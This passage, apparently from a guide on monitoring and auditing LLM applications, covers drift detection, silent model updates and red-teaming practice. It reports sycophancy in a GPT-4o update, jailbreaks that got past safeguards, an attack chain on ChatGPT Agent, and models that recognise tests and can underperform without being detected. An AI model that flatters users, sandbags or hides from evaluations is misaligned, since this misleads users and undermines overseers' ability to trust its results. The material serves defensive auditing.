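|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which looked like a good trade |
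| Old reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour; a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn | March 26 to April 10 | The bug affected only resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
| Prompt instruction limiting the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Several weeks of internal testing found no decline in the evaluations chosen |

The deletion bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive because it no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change that introduced the bug had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. After the complaints began, the company took more than a week to find the cause. When it later had two of its models review the faulty code along with the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

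Engineers investigated the length limit by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations on each version. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction. The earlier tests had not included a task that revealed the problem.

Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Anthropic says it was able to identify and fix them because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has more of its staff use the exact version customers get. It also promised longer trial periods and gradual releases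 for changes that might reduce intelligence.

Both accounts come from the company that made the mistakes, and outsiders can't check most of the details. But the accounts are embarrassing enough to be credible, and the exact figures don't affect the main lesson, which is that a well-resourced company running many checks still learned of these declines from its users.

### An update that users liked

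In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the launch, the update did well in the usual offline evaluations and in an A/B test that gave it to a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update because the test users liked it. The release was complete on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

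This decline lasted days rather than weeks, probably because it affected everyone who used the model and was easy to recognise in a conversation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. A subtler version at the shop could last much longer. If the assistant started agreeing with customers who misremembered the return period, its ratings might even rise. Scorers would miss the fault at any sample size unless the quality standard included a check for it. OpenAI has added sycophancy to its release checks and now treats such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B results are good.

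### Companies that use other companies' models

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, offers an agent that investigates failures in customers' computer systems. In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton describes a feature that gave the agent the name of the affected service at the start of each investigation. The feature worked in a handful of tests, but it also pulled in a lot of irrelevant information, and other kinds of investigation got worse. Nothing crashed and no test failed, so the team learned of the damage only when the agent began missing causes throughout the company's internal use, before customers had access.

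Datadog then built a large collection of past incidents with known causes. The first version contained only the evidence related to each cause, which made the agent look better than it was. When the team added unrelated services and background errors, the pass rate fell by about 11%, but the results predicted live performance better. Engineers now compare scores by technology, type of problem and difficulty. In a recent trial, a new reasoning strategy did well on a small subset of cases but made the agent worse overall when tested on the full collection. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, Datadog used the same collection to find out within days which kinds of investigation the model improved and which it worsened.

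The Executive Brief's *Sonnet 4.5 broke a JSON contract in production* summarises a case from an unnamed team whose system turned questions into database reports. After the team upgraded from Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 4.5, the model sometimes put the date and region filters into a description field, where the next program ignored them. A manager who asked for north-east figures from January to March could receive figures for all regions and all years. Returning to the old model was slow because the team had added connections to other systems and tested them only with the new model. The account is second-hand and the company is unnamed, so it deserves less weight than Datadog's. The mechanism is plausible, though, and a complete, well-formatted report on the wrong period would raise no error.

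### How many scored responses reveal a change?

Suppose that 5% of an application's responses normally fail and that a bug raises this to 35% in the requests it affects (both figures are invented). If the bug affects 16% of requests, the overall failure rate is 0.84 × 5% + 0.16 × 35% = 9.8%. The team compares a sample from before the change with an equally large one from after it. The usual approximation for the size of each sample is

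n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that the test raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test detects a change of this size four times out of five. For 5% and 9.8%, n is about 460.

| Responses compared | Failure rate before and after | Scored responses needed per period |
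|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 16% of it affected | 5% and 9.8% | about 460 |
| All traffic, 0.8% of it affected | 5% and 5.24% | about 132,000 |
| Only the affected requests | 5% and 35% | about 25 |
| A group in which half the requests are affected | 5% and 20% | about 70 |

When the fault affects 0.8% of requests instead of 16%, the change in the overall rate is 20 times smaller. The required sample grows roughly with the square of that factor, to almost 300 times the size. The shop would have to score more than a full day's traffic before the change and again after it. With rates like these, Anthropic would have struggled to see the original routing error in an overall score, but could have seen it fairly easily at its peak.

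The formula assumes perfect scoring, but the shop's LLM judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. It would flag 8.75% of responses before the 16% fault and 12.35% during it. Detecting that difference takes about 1,140 responses per period instead of 460. If the judge's error rates stay constant, the team can compare the flagged rates without correcting them first.

Small declines in evaluation scores are hard to confirm for the same reason. Suppose a prompt edit lowers an evaluation's pass rate from 70% to 67%. By the same formula, the team would need about 3,760 runs with each prompt to confirm the drop. Running both prompts on the same tasks usually reduces that number, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

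Detecting a gradual decline requires a fixed reference point. If ageing help pages raise the failure rate by 0.2 percentage points a week, it goes from 5% to 9.8% in 24 weeks. Detecting that total rise by comparison with the first week's rate takes 460 responses per sample. Detecting only the first week's rise would take about 190,000 per sample, so a team that compares each week only with the previous one could go the whole half year without seeing a significant change.

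### Finding the right slice

A slice is a part of the traffic that shares a property, such as a server pool, prompt version or language. A large fault is obvious in a slice that contains exactly the affected requests, as the third row of the table shows. If the fault affected 0.8% of traffic, a uniform sample of 1,000 requests would include only about eight affected ones. But the shop handles 800 affected requests a day, so it could easily draw 25 from the slice.

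A team can trace a decline to part of its traffic only if its log records what distinguishes that part, such as the hardware that produced each answer. In 2025, OpenAI received a growing number of complaints about Codex, its coding agent, although neither internal use nor the main product metrics showed a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace each complaint to the hardware behind the answer. The engineers also evaluated each type of hardware separately and found that some older machines did slightly worse. OpenAI removed those machines.

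The engineers found several other small problems but no single large one. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in constrained generation made the model switch languages mid-answer. Users were also connecting more tools, and more sessions grew so long that Codex had to replace the conversation with a summary, which reduced performance in evaluations. The overall metrics combined all of these effects into one number, which barely moved.

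In *Who Drifted* (2026), Li shows this dilution in an experiment with recorded chatbot answers. A simulated fault made the answers on one topic worse on one criterion. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild version of the fault, even when a strong judge scored 30% of the responses, but a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same number of scores.

### False alarms from many slices and frequent checks

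Watching more slices also causes more false alarms. If the shop combines five languages, four server pools and two prompt versions, it has 40 slices. When nothing has changed, testing each at the 5% level produces two false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 87% (1 − 0.95^40).

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level among the tests. Each of the 40 slices is then tested at 0.125%, and the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. The stricter level only doubles the sample needed to detect a rise from 5% to 35%, from about 25 responses per period in each slice to about 50. Another option is to test each slice at the 5% level, retest any that fail on a fresh sample, and alert an engineer only when a slice fails twice.

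Frequent checking causes the same problem. Running a separate test every day at the 5% level gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. Li tested a procedure that checks a moving window of recent scores after every new score, which he describes as standard industry practice. On streams where nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs with one dataset and 67% with another. A team that receives so many false alarms will probably start ignoring the alarms.

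### Control charts and sequential tests

Factories have long used control charts to watch a process without reacting to ordinary variation. The simplest kind plots each day's rate and raises an alarm if it goes outside

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the normal failure rate and n the number of responses scored that day. For a rate of 5% and 1,000 responses, the upper limit is about 7.1%, and false alarms occur roughly once a year. A day at 9.8% would almost certainly exceed the limit.

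This chart is slow to detect small changes because it judges each day alone. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 5.5%)

Here xₜ is the failure rate on day t, and 5.5% is halfway between the normal rate and 6%, the lowest elevated rate the team cares about. Suppose the rates on four days are 6.2%, 5.8%, 6.5% and 5.9%. None is above 7.1%, but the sum after each day is 0.7, 1.0, 2.0 and 2.4 points. With an alarm level of 2.1 points, which also gives a false alarm about once a year, the chart raises an alarm on the fourth day. It would detect a lasting rise to 6% in about five days on average, compared with 13 for the simpler chart.

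Sequential tests go further and let the team look after every response. Many use an e-process, which works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it after each response by

1 + λ(x − 0.05)

where x is 1 for a bad response and 0 for an acceptable one, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 1, a bad response multiplies the money by 1.95 and an acceptable one by 0.95. If the true failure rate is still 5%, these gains and losses balance on average (0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1). A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the money has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however often the team looks. If the failure rate is 9.8% from the start, the money reaches 20 after roughly 170 responses on average. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026)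 explains that tests of this kind remain valid even if the team decides as it goes along what to sample and when to stop.

A long healthy period would use up most of the money and delay a later alarm. Li's version therefore adjusts each bet to the earlier results. Related methods called e-detectors are designed for changes that begin partway through. In Li's comparison, the adjusted test raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams and detected a subtle real change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. A conventional detector related to CUSUM also had few false alarms, but it detected the same change in only 8% and 40% of runs.

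These guarantees depend on assumptions that real traffic may violate. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed data from real forecasting systems through e-detectors, which raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The shop's questions differ between weekdays and weekends and change completely before Christmas, so its failure rate probably varies a little even when nothing is broken. Before relying on any detector, the team should run it on old data from healthy periods and count the alarms.

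### When the judge changes instead

A falling score may also mean that the LLM judge has become stricter. The judge is often an outside supplier's model, so it can change without notice, just as the assistant can. If the team responds by rolling back a prompt that was working well, it loses that prompt's improvements and doesn't fix the real cause.

Li's solution is to have the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled responses, called anchors. Changes to the assistant can't affect these old responses, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed. To test this, Li switched the judge from one Google model to a newer, slightly more lenient one. With 200 anchors and one anchor scored for every five live responses, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 anchors, scored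 a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

Too few anchors can be worse than none. In a simulation with the smaller set, when the judge became much harsher, the main monitor usually raised its alarm long before the anchors did, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. Waiting for the anchors before deciding on the cause reduces such mistakes but delays the diagnosis. The experiments used recorded data and judges from one company, so the shop shouldn't copy the exact numbers. It already has people label 200 responses a day, so setting aside one day's labels as anchors would take little extra work.

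### Watching a model service from outside

A company that uses someone else's model can also test the service directly, by sending it the same inputs at intervals and comparing the answers. The main difficulty is that answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from 2023, in which a single version contradicted itself on 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. It also cites a 2026 experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name was the same. *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of text from different dates with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions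 are.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect model changes than comparing long answers. The method sends the single letter "x" every hour, asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities the model assigned to the top candidates for that token. Because these numbers vary between identical requests, the method averages them over 24 requests and measures the mean absolute difference from the averages for the previous 24. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single additional step of training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

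The researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. They reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. Even with this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, and none affected the 19 OpenAI services. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier cases, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it made changes regularly. The 37 changes are unconfirmed, so some may be false alarms, and the rule may have missed smaller changes.

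*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from its output alone. It doesn't need log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model services, returned. The method looks for short inputs on which the model is almost evenly split between two tokens, because a tiny change in the model can then make it favor one of them. It found such inputs for 78% of 131 services. Over 23 days of monitoring 53 services, it detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model.

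These methods show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse at helping customers. They also work poorly for faults that affect few requests. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, an hourly probe would encounter it only about once in five days. The shop can best use these methods as an inexpensive trigger for its own evaluations, which the team runs on the new version when the tracker reports a change.

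Providers' announcements can't replace such tests. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers. Eight published release notes, but these covered new models and prices much more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. All nine providers offered dated or versioned names, and using one of these protects the shop from a planned replacement. It wouldn't have protected anyone from Anthropic's routing error, because requests with the correct model name went to the wrong servers.

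None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety evaluations. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence, and providers may have internal controls they don't publish. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, already identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so the technical obstacle doesn't seem large. Contracts may be a bigger obstacle, because six of the nine have terms that forbid benchmarking or could discourage it. The shop should therefore read its supplier's terms before setting up a tracker.

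## What does a security audit find that the other two layers miss?

Suppose someone discovers how to make the shop's assistant pay refunds that the policy forbids, and does it in ten conversations in a month (invented figures, like the shop's others below). The inline guardrail doesn't recognise the attack, so it records ten normal conversations. If one response in each conversation shows the fault and the team samples 1% of responses, the chance that the month's sample contains at least one of them is

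1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096

or about 10%. The LLM judge, with its sensitivity of 0.80, must then recognise the fault, which lowers the chance to just under 8%. Even then, the response would be one of about 2,400 that the judge flags that month. To have a 95% chance of drawing even one of the ten, the shop would need to sample about 26% of its traffic, or 26,000 responses a day.

Oversampling responses that the guardrail flagged or customers disliked wouldn't help much here, because the guardrail flagged none of the successful attacks and a person who has just received an undeserved refund is unlikely to press the thumbs-down button. Successful attackers also have no reason to complain, so the team can't rely on the kind of complaints that eventually alerted Anthropic and OpenAI to their declines in quality.

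Some attacks don't appear in the application's log. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* mentions outside researchers who showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The weakness was in how the services transmitted data. Because the eavesdropper didn't have to send the model anything, neither a guardrail nor an evaluation of sampled traffic could have detected the attack, even if every request had been sampled.

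### Scope and threat model

The shop and the testers first agree in writing on what the testers may attack, for how long, and whom to call about an urgent finding. The safest target is a copy of the assistant with invented customer records, so that a successful attack exposes no real person's address. The copy needs the same prompts, tools, guardrails and permissions as the live system, because a difference in any of them could hide a flaw or create one that the live system doesn't have.

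A security audit also needs a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they can reach and what harm could follow. Microsoft's red team describes each attack by the system under test, the person the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness that makes the attack possible and the attack's impact. The team recommends starting from the impact and working backwards, because starting from known attacks may produce findings that don't matter to the product. By October 2024, it had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Its paper draws lessons from these and presents five case studies, but doesn't measure how often each approach works.

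For the shop, the worst impacts might be a fraudulent refund, a stolen parcel and the disclosure of another customer's address. The testers would work backwards from these impacts and ask who could cause each one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* distinguishes seven kinds of attacker. The least powerful can only send messages and read the replies. Others can put material where the application will retrieve it, tamper with a software component the application depends on, or change settings as insiders. If the shop lets outside sellers write product descriptions, a seller could attack through that text, and an audit that tests only the chat window won't cover this.

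Testers can imitate ordinary users as well as attackers. Microsoft's testers do both, and the ordinary users they play include people in emotional distress. They think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who didn't try to get it. In the shop's audit, one tester could play a confused customer who gives the wrong order number three times.

### How much access should testers get?

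Testers can work with an ordinary customer's account or with inside information. In 2025, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, unusually deep access to its safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this access covered unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI could also switch off individual protections during a test, and it disabled the system that bans abusive accounts.

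Inside information saves time because testers can see why a guardrail stopped an attempt, but the results overstate what an outsider could do in the same number of hours. The shop could give its testers the assistant's prompt, the list of tools and the guardrail's verdicts for most of the audit, then have them use an ordinary account on the last day. If an attack works only with inside information, the flaw still needs fixing, but perhaps less urgently.

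### Manual and automated attempts

People usually begin by learning what the assistant will do, guessing where a rule might fail, and changing their approach after each reply. Once an attack looks promising, a program can try many variations of it.

In the usual automated set-up, one model writes attacks, the application responds, and a judge model decides whether each attack succeeded. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) recommends relying mainly on automated tools and reserving human experts for complex or new kinds of attack. It also warns that attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than fixed test sets suggest, with success rates above 90% against many recent defences for which rates near zero had been reported.

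The review searched five databases for open-access computer science papers from 2022 to 2025. It excluded arXiv, the site where AI researchers post most of their papers first, although many of the works it discusses are preprints. Its three authors work for Infosys, an IT services company. They didn't run an experiment comparing people with programs, so their recommendation is informed opinion. Microsoft's experience partly supports the recommendation. Its testers moved from fully manual work to heavy use of PyRIT, their own automation software, because they had too many products to test by hand. They still rely on people to choose targets, devise attacks on whole systems and recognise new kinds of harm.

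Automation is especially useful for faults that appear only on some runs. If an attack works 5% of the time, a single attempt will miss it 95% of the time. Fifty attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92) and a rough estimate of the attack's success rate. Microsoft's testers also sent each prompt 50 times when they checked an image generator for gender bias, and they labelled the results by hand.

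The attempts have to suit the application. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a banking chatbot, where a success rate means little unless the test prompts concern banking. From a standard collection of harmful requests, the shop would learn whether its assistant can write something dangerous, which the model's supplier has probably tested already, but not whether it will refund an order twice.

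### Grading and severity

Someone then has to decide which attempts succeeded. Most teams use LLM judges for this, but attacks can fool the judges too, so an application can appear secure because its judge is weak. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study in which modest changes to the answers' style raised a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. In the worst case, deliberate manipulation made a judge pass every harmful answer as safe.

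*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used a stricter procedure. The researchers ran hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, based on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of five judge models then regraded every apparent success, and at least four had to agree. Using the same panel for all three models makes the comparison fairer. The panel regraded only apparent successes, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't find successes that the first grader missed. Estimating how many were missed would require regrading a random sample of the apparent failures.

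Microsoft's testers find LLM judges good enough for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. They rely on specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. The shop can check for its most serious faults more easily, by using ordinary code to see whether the test database now contains a refund that the policy forbids. When an attack tries to change a record, this check is more reliable than judging the assistant's wording.

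Severity depends on how much harm a flaw allows, how often the attack works and who could carry it out. Suppose an attack produces a wrongful refund of $200, works 5% of the time, and anybody with an account can try it 100 times a day. Each attacker would cause an expected loss of $1,000 a day, so a low success rate doesn't make the flaw minor. A flaw that works every time but only makes the assistant write a rude poem would rank lower.

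Harmful content is harder to rate than a conventional security flaw, which is usually reproducible and has a clear cause. According to Microsoft's paper, testers who find one bad reply may not know how often similar prompts would produce it, why it happened or whether everyone would consider it harmful.

### Repair and retest

The people who find a flaw often don't repair it. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams fix them, so the red team's report needs enough detail for the product teams to reproduce the attack.

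In one of Microsoft's case studies, testers examined an AI application that processed videos and found an outdated component that could give an attacker access to internal systems. This was an ordinary software fault, and a team that had tested only the language model would have missed it. The developers updated the component, which removed the known flaw. They also isolated it from the network, so a future flaw in it should do less damage.

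The shop has a similar choice with the forbidden refunds. It could train the guardrail to recognise the testers' attack, or it could have ordinary code check every refund against the policy before paying it. The code would block forbidden refunds even when the attack is one that nobody has thought of yet.

After the repair, the testers repeat the original attack and try variations of it. They should also send innocent requests to check that the repair doesn't block them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, followed by new rounds of attacks with the company's latest automated tools. The new rounds are necessary because a model can pass the regression tests by resisting only the attacks in them.

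### Who should do the testing?

| Tester | Most likely to find | Main costs | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | Faults that depend on close knowledge of the product, its data and its permissions | Salaries | Mistakes in assumptions the testers share with the developers |
| Outside specialists | Combinations of weaknesses, and flaws in the design of the guardrails | Fees, and staff time to arrange access and explain the system | Anything outside the agreed scope or dates |
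| Public bounty | Unusual ideas from many people | Rewards for valid reports, and staff time to read the invalid ones | Faults that earn no reward |
| Automated attackers | Variations on known attacks, and faults that appear only on some runs | Computing, and checks on the reported successes | New kinds of attack, and faults the judge can't recognise |

Automated attackers and outside specialists both tested GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured on a standard AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, the search would have cost about $1 million.

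OpenAI tried the best jailbreak from this search on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the attacker completed 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

Outside testers still found ways around the safeguards. Four private companies tested them for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks it was told about, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones.

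Fixing the best known attack hadn't stopped the others, but an organisation that looked only at the automated result, a fall from 10% to zero, could have concluded that the problem was solved. The comparison with the automated search isn't quite even, because the institute could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as it worked. Its testers may also have used automated tools.

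Bounties pay testers for the flaws they find instead of the hours they work. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025). Only jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons counted. Anthropic limited the programme to invited researchers so that it could respond quickly to their reports. Testers in a later bounty found one serious vulnerability in the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++.

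Such narrow terms encourage people to work hard on a single question but provide almost no information about anything else. A researcher who noticed that Claude gave bad medical advice would have earned nothing for reporting it. If the shop offered a bounty, it should probably name the outcomes it fears, such as a wrongful refund, without prescribing how researchers must produce them.

Public competitions attract more people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) uses data from a competition to attack AI agents, run with the security company Gray Swan. The institute says its agent red teaming with Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. That number depends on how many people took part and how long they tried, and many of the entries may be repeat finds of the same weakness, so it doesn't measure how insecure agents are.

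OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing on its biological safeguards alone. The shop is too small to test on that scale, but it doesn't have to repeat its supplier's work. No supplier will test the shop's refund tool or account permissions, so a week of skilled work on those would probably find more than a week of trying to jailbreak the underlying model.

### How long do safeguards hold?

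The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested, so the effort a jailbreak takes is more informative than whether one exists. Its trends report compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The second model took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

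This is real progress, but the comparison involves only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other kinds of harmful request. Judging the model by the five-hour figure alone would overestimate the time needed to break it on those other requests by a factor of about 30.

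More capable models were not much harder to attack. In the competition data, the institute compared each model's score on difficult science questions with its resistance to attack and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute credits the improvements mainly to the effort companies put into their defences. The shop can't assume that upgrading to a more capable model will make its assistant safer. Its supplier's safeguards against biological weapons requests may not protect its refunds either, because some safeguards cover only one category of request.

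The hours also measure only the time it takes to find an attack. After an expert has spent seven hours on a jailbreak and posted it online, the next person may need only minutes to use it. A company that relies on the effort figure has to watch for published attacks and respond quickly.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, specialists from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. They had received early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

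The specialists at first thought an attacker couldn't use the flaws because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the sequence worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

A guardrail that checked one step at a time would have struggled to catch this attack, because the danger came from the combination of steps. The attack got past several AI-based protections. A sample of ordinary traffic would contain no examples unless a criminal had already used the same sequence. Finding the attack also required knowledge of both conventional computer security and language models. The shop may need two people for its audit, because someone who is good at persuading chatbots may know little about login sessions.

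From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute met with OpenAI about once a week and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described configuration mistakes, found by testing the complete product, that let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Even a perfect classifier could not have caught content it never received, and its error rates on test examples would not have revealed the problem.

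OpenAI responded by repairing software, changing how it enforced its policies and training its classifiers further. In the institute's view, the safeguards became substantially stronger. Most of these details come from OpenAI's own account, which presents the collaboration as a success, and a company is more likely to publicise flaws it fixed in a day than ones that took months.

### What does a clean audit prove?

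An audit that finds nothing is evidence only about the attacks its testers tried. If they had no access to the sellers' product descriptions, the audit did not test prompt injection through them. It can also miss failures in languages the testers did not use. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in safety training. Microsoft calls for more research on languages with less training data. Srivastava and colleagues are more pessimistic about guardrails outside English. The shop should include Portuguese in its own audit instead of relying on either view.

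In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed red-teaming exercises in the AI industry and related research. They consider red teaming valuable, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". A company can truthfully announce that experts tested its product without saying what they were allowed to test, so the announcement is much more informative if it includes the scope, access, hours and findings.

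A clean audit also can't put an upper limit on the failure rate, as the rule of three does for a clean random sample. Suppose one possible message in a million would make the assistant reveal another customer's address. Testers who sent 3,000 random messages would have a 99.7% chance of missing every such message. An attacker who found one would send it every time, so its rarity would offer no protection.

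Counting hours is slightly better than counting messages, because hours measure the effort spent searching for a flaw. Suppose two testers find nothing in 40 hours of work. If people like them found flaws at a steady random rate, that result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with one discovery every 13 hours (40/3 ≈ 13). Even this is optimistic, because real discoveries aren't steady and criminals may have more time or different skills. The shop can fairly say that two skilled people with stated access found no flaw in 40 hours, which gives some idea of how much effort an attack would take.

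Microsoft's paper similarly argues that no system is foolproof, so the purpose of security work is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. The shop can achieve this more easily than a company guarding against biological weapons can. If a flaw takes 40 hours to find and the refund tool pays at most $50 a day to any account, most thieves will look elsewhere. A lower refund limit could therefore protect the shop more cheaply than another week of testing.

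### Models that recognise a test

The model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report describes an automated search of more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests for signs that models had deliberately underperformed. The search found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, but in a few cases a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently. The search could have missed models whose reasoning about underperforming did not appear in the transcripts.

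Newer models may recognise tests more often. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The figure is second-hand, and awareness doesn't necessarily change behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to. That experiment shows only what the model can do under instruction, and in other tests OpenAI found it better aligned than its predecessor.

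These results matter most for audits of the model's own conduct, such as whether it takes actions that nobody requested. If the model behaved more carefully when tested, the audit's results would look too good. The effect on audits that test outside attacks is less clear. A model that suspects it is being tested might refuse more often, which would make the application seem harder to break than it is.

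Testers can reduce the problem by making their inputs look like normal use. To simulate normal use while preparing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had the new model write the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates of forbidden content typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. The simulation estimates ordinary behaviour and doesn't search for attacks, but the shop's testers could adapt it by starting with a redacted customer conversation and introducing the attack partway through. They could use realistic names and order numbers, since an account called "Test User 7" with an order for one "sample product" would make it fairly obvious that the conversation is a test.

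### Is red teaming too episodic?

Zhang and colleagues argue that teams should treat attacks and failures as normal operating conditions. They compare LLM applications with office computer networks, where security staff watch for intrusions continuously and follow a prepared procedure when they find one. An audit examines one version of the application during one period, so its report won't cover changes the shop makes to its prompt the following week or new kinds of attack that appear later.

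This is a good argument against relying on audits alone, but a weaker one for replacing them with monitoring, because someone has to specify what a monitor looks for. Zhang and colleagues propose watching for signs such as unexpected fields in a tool's output or a sudden change in a frequently retrieved document. These are sensible, but people chose them because someone had already found the corresponding attacks. In the invented refund case, a monitor built from last year's attacks could check all ten conversations without raising an alarm.

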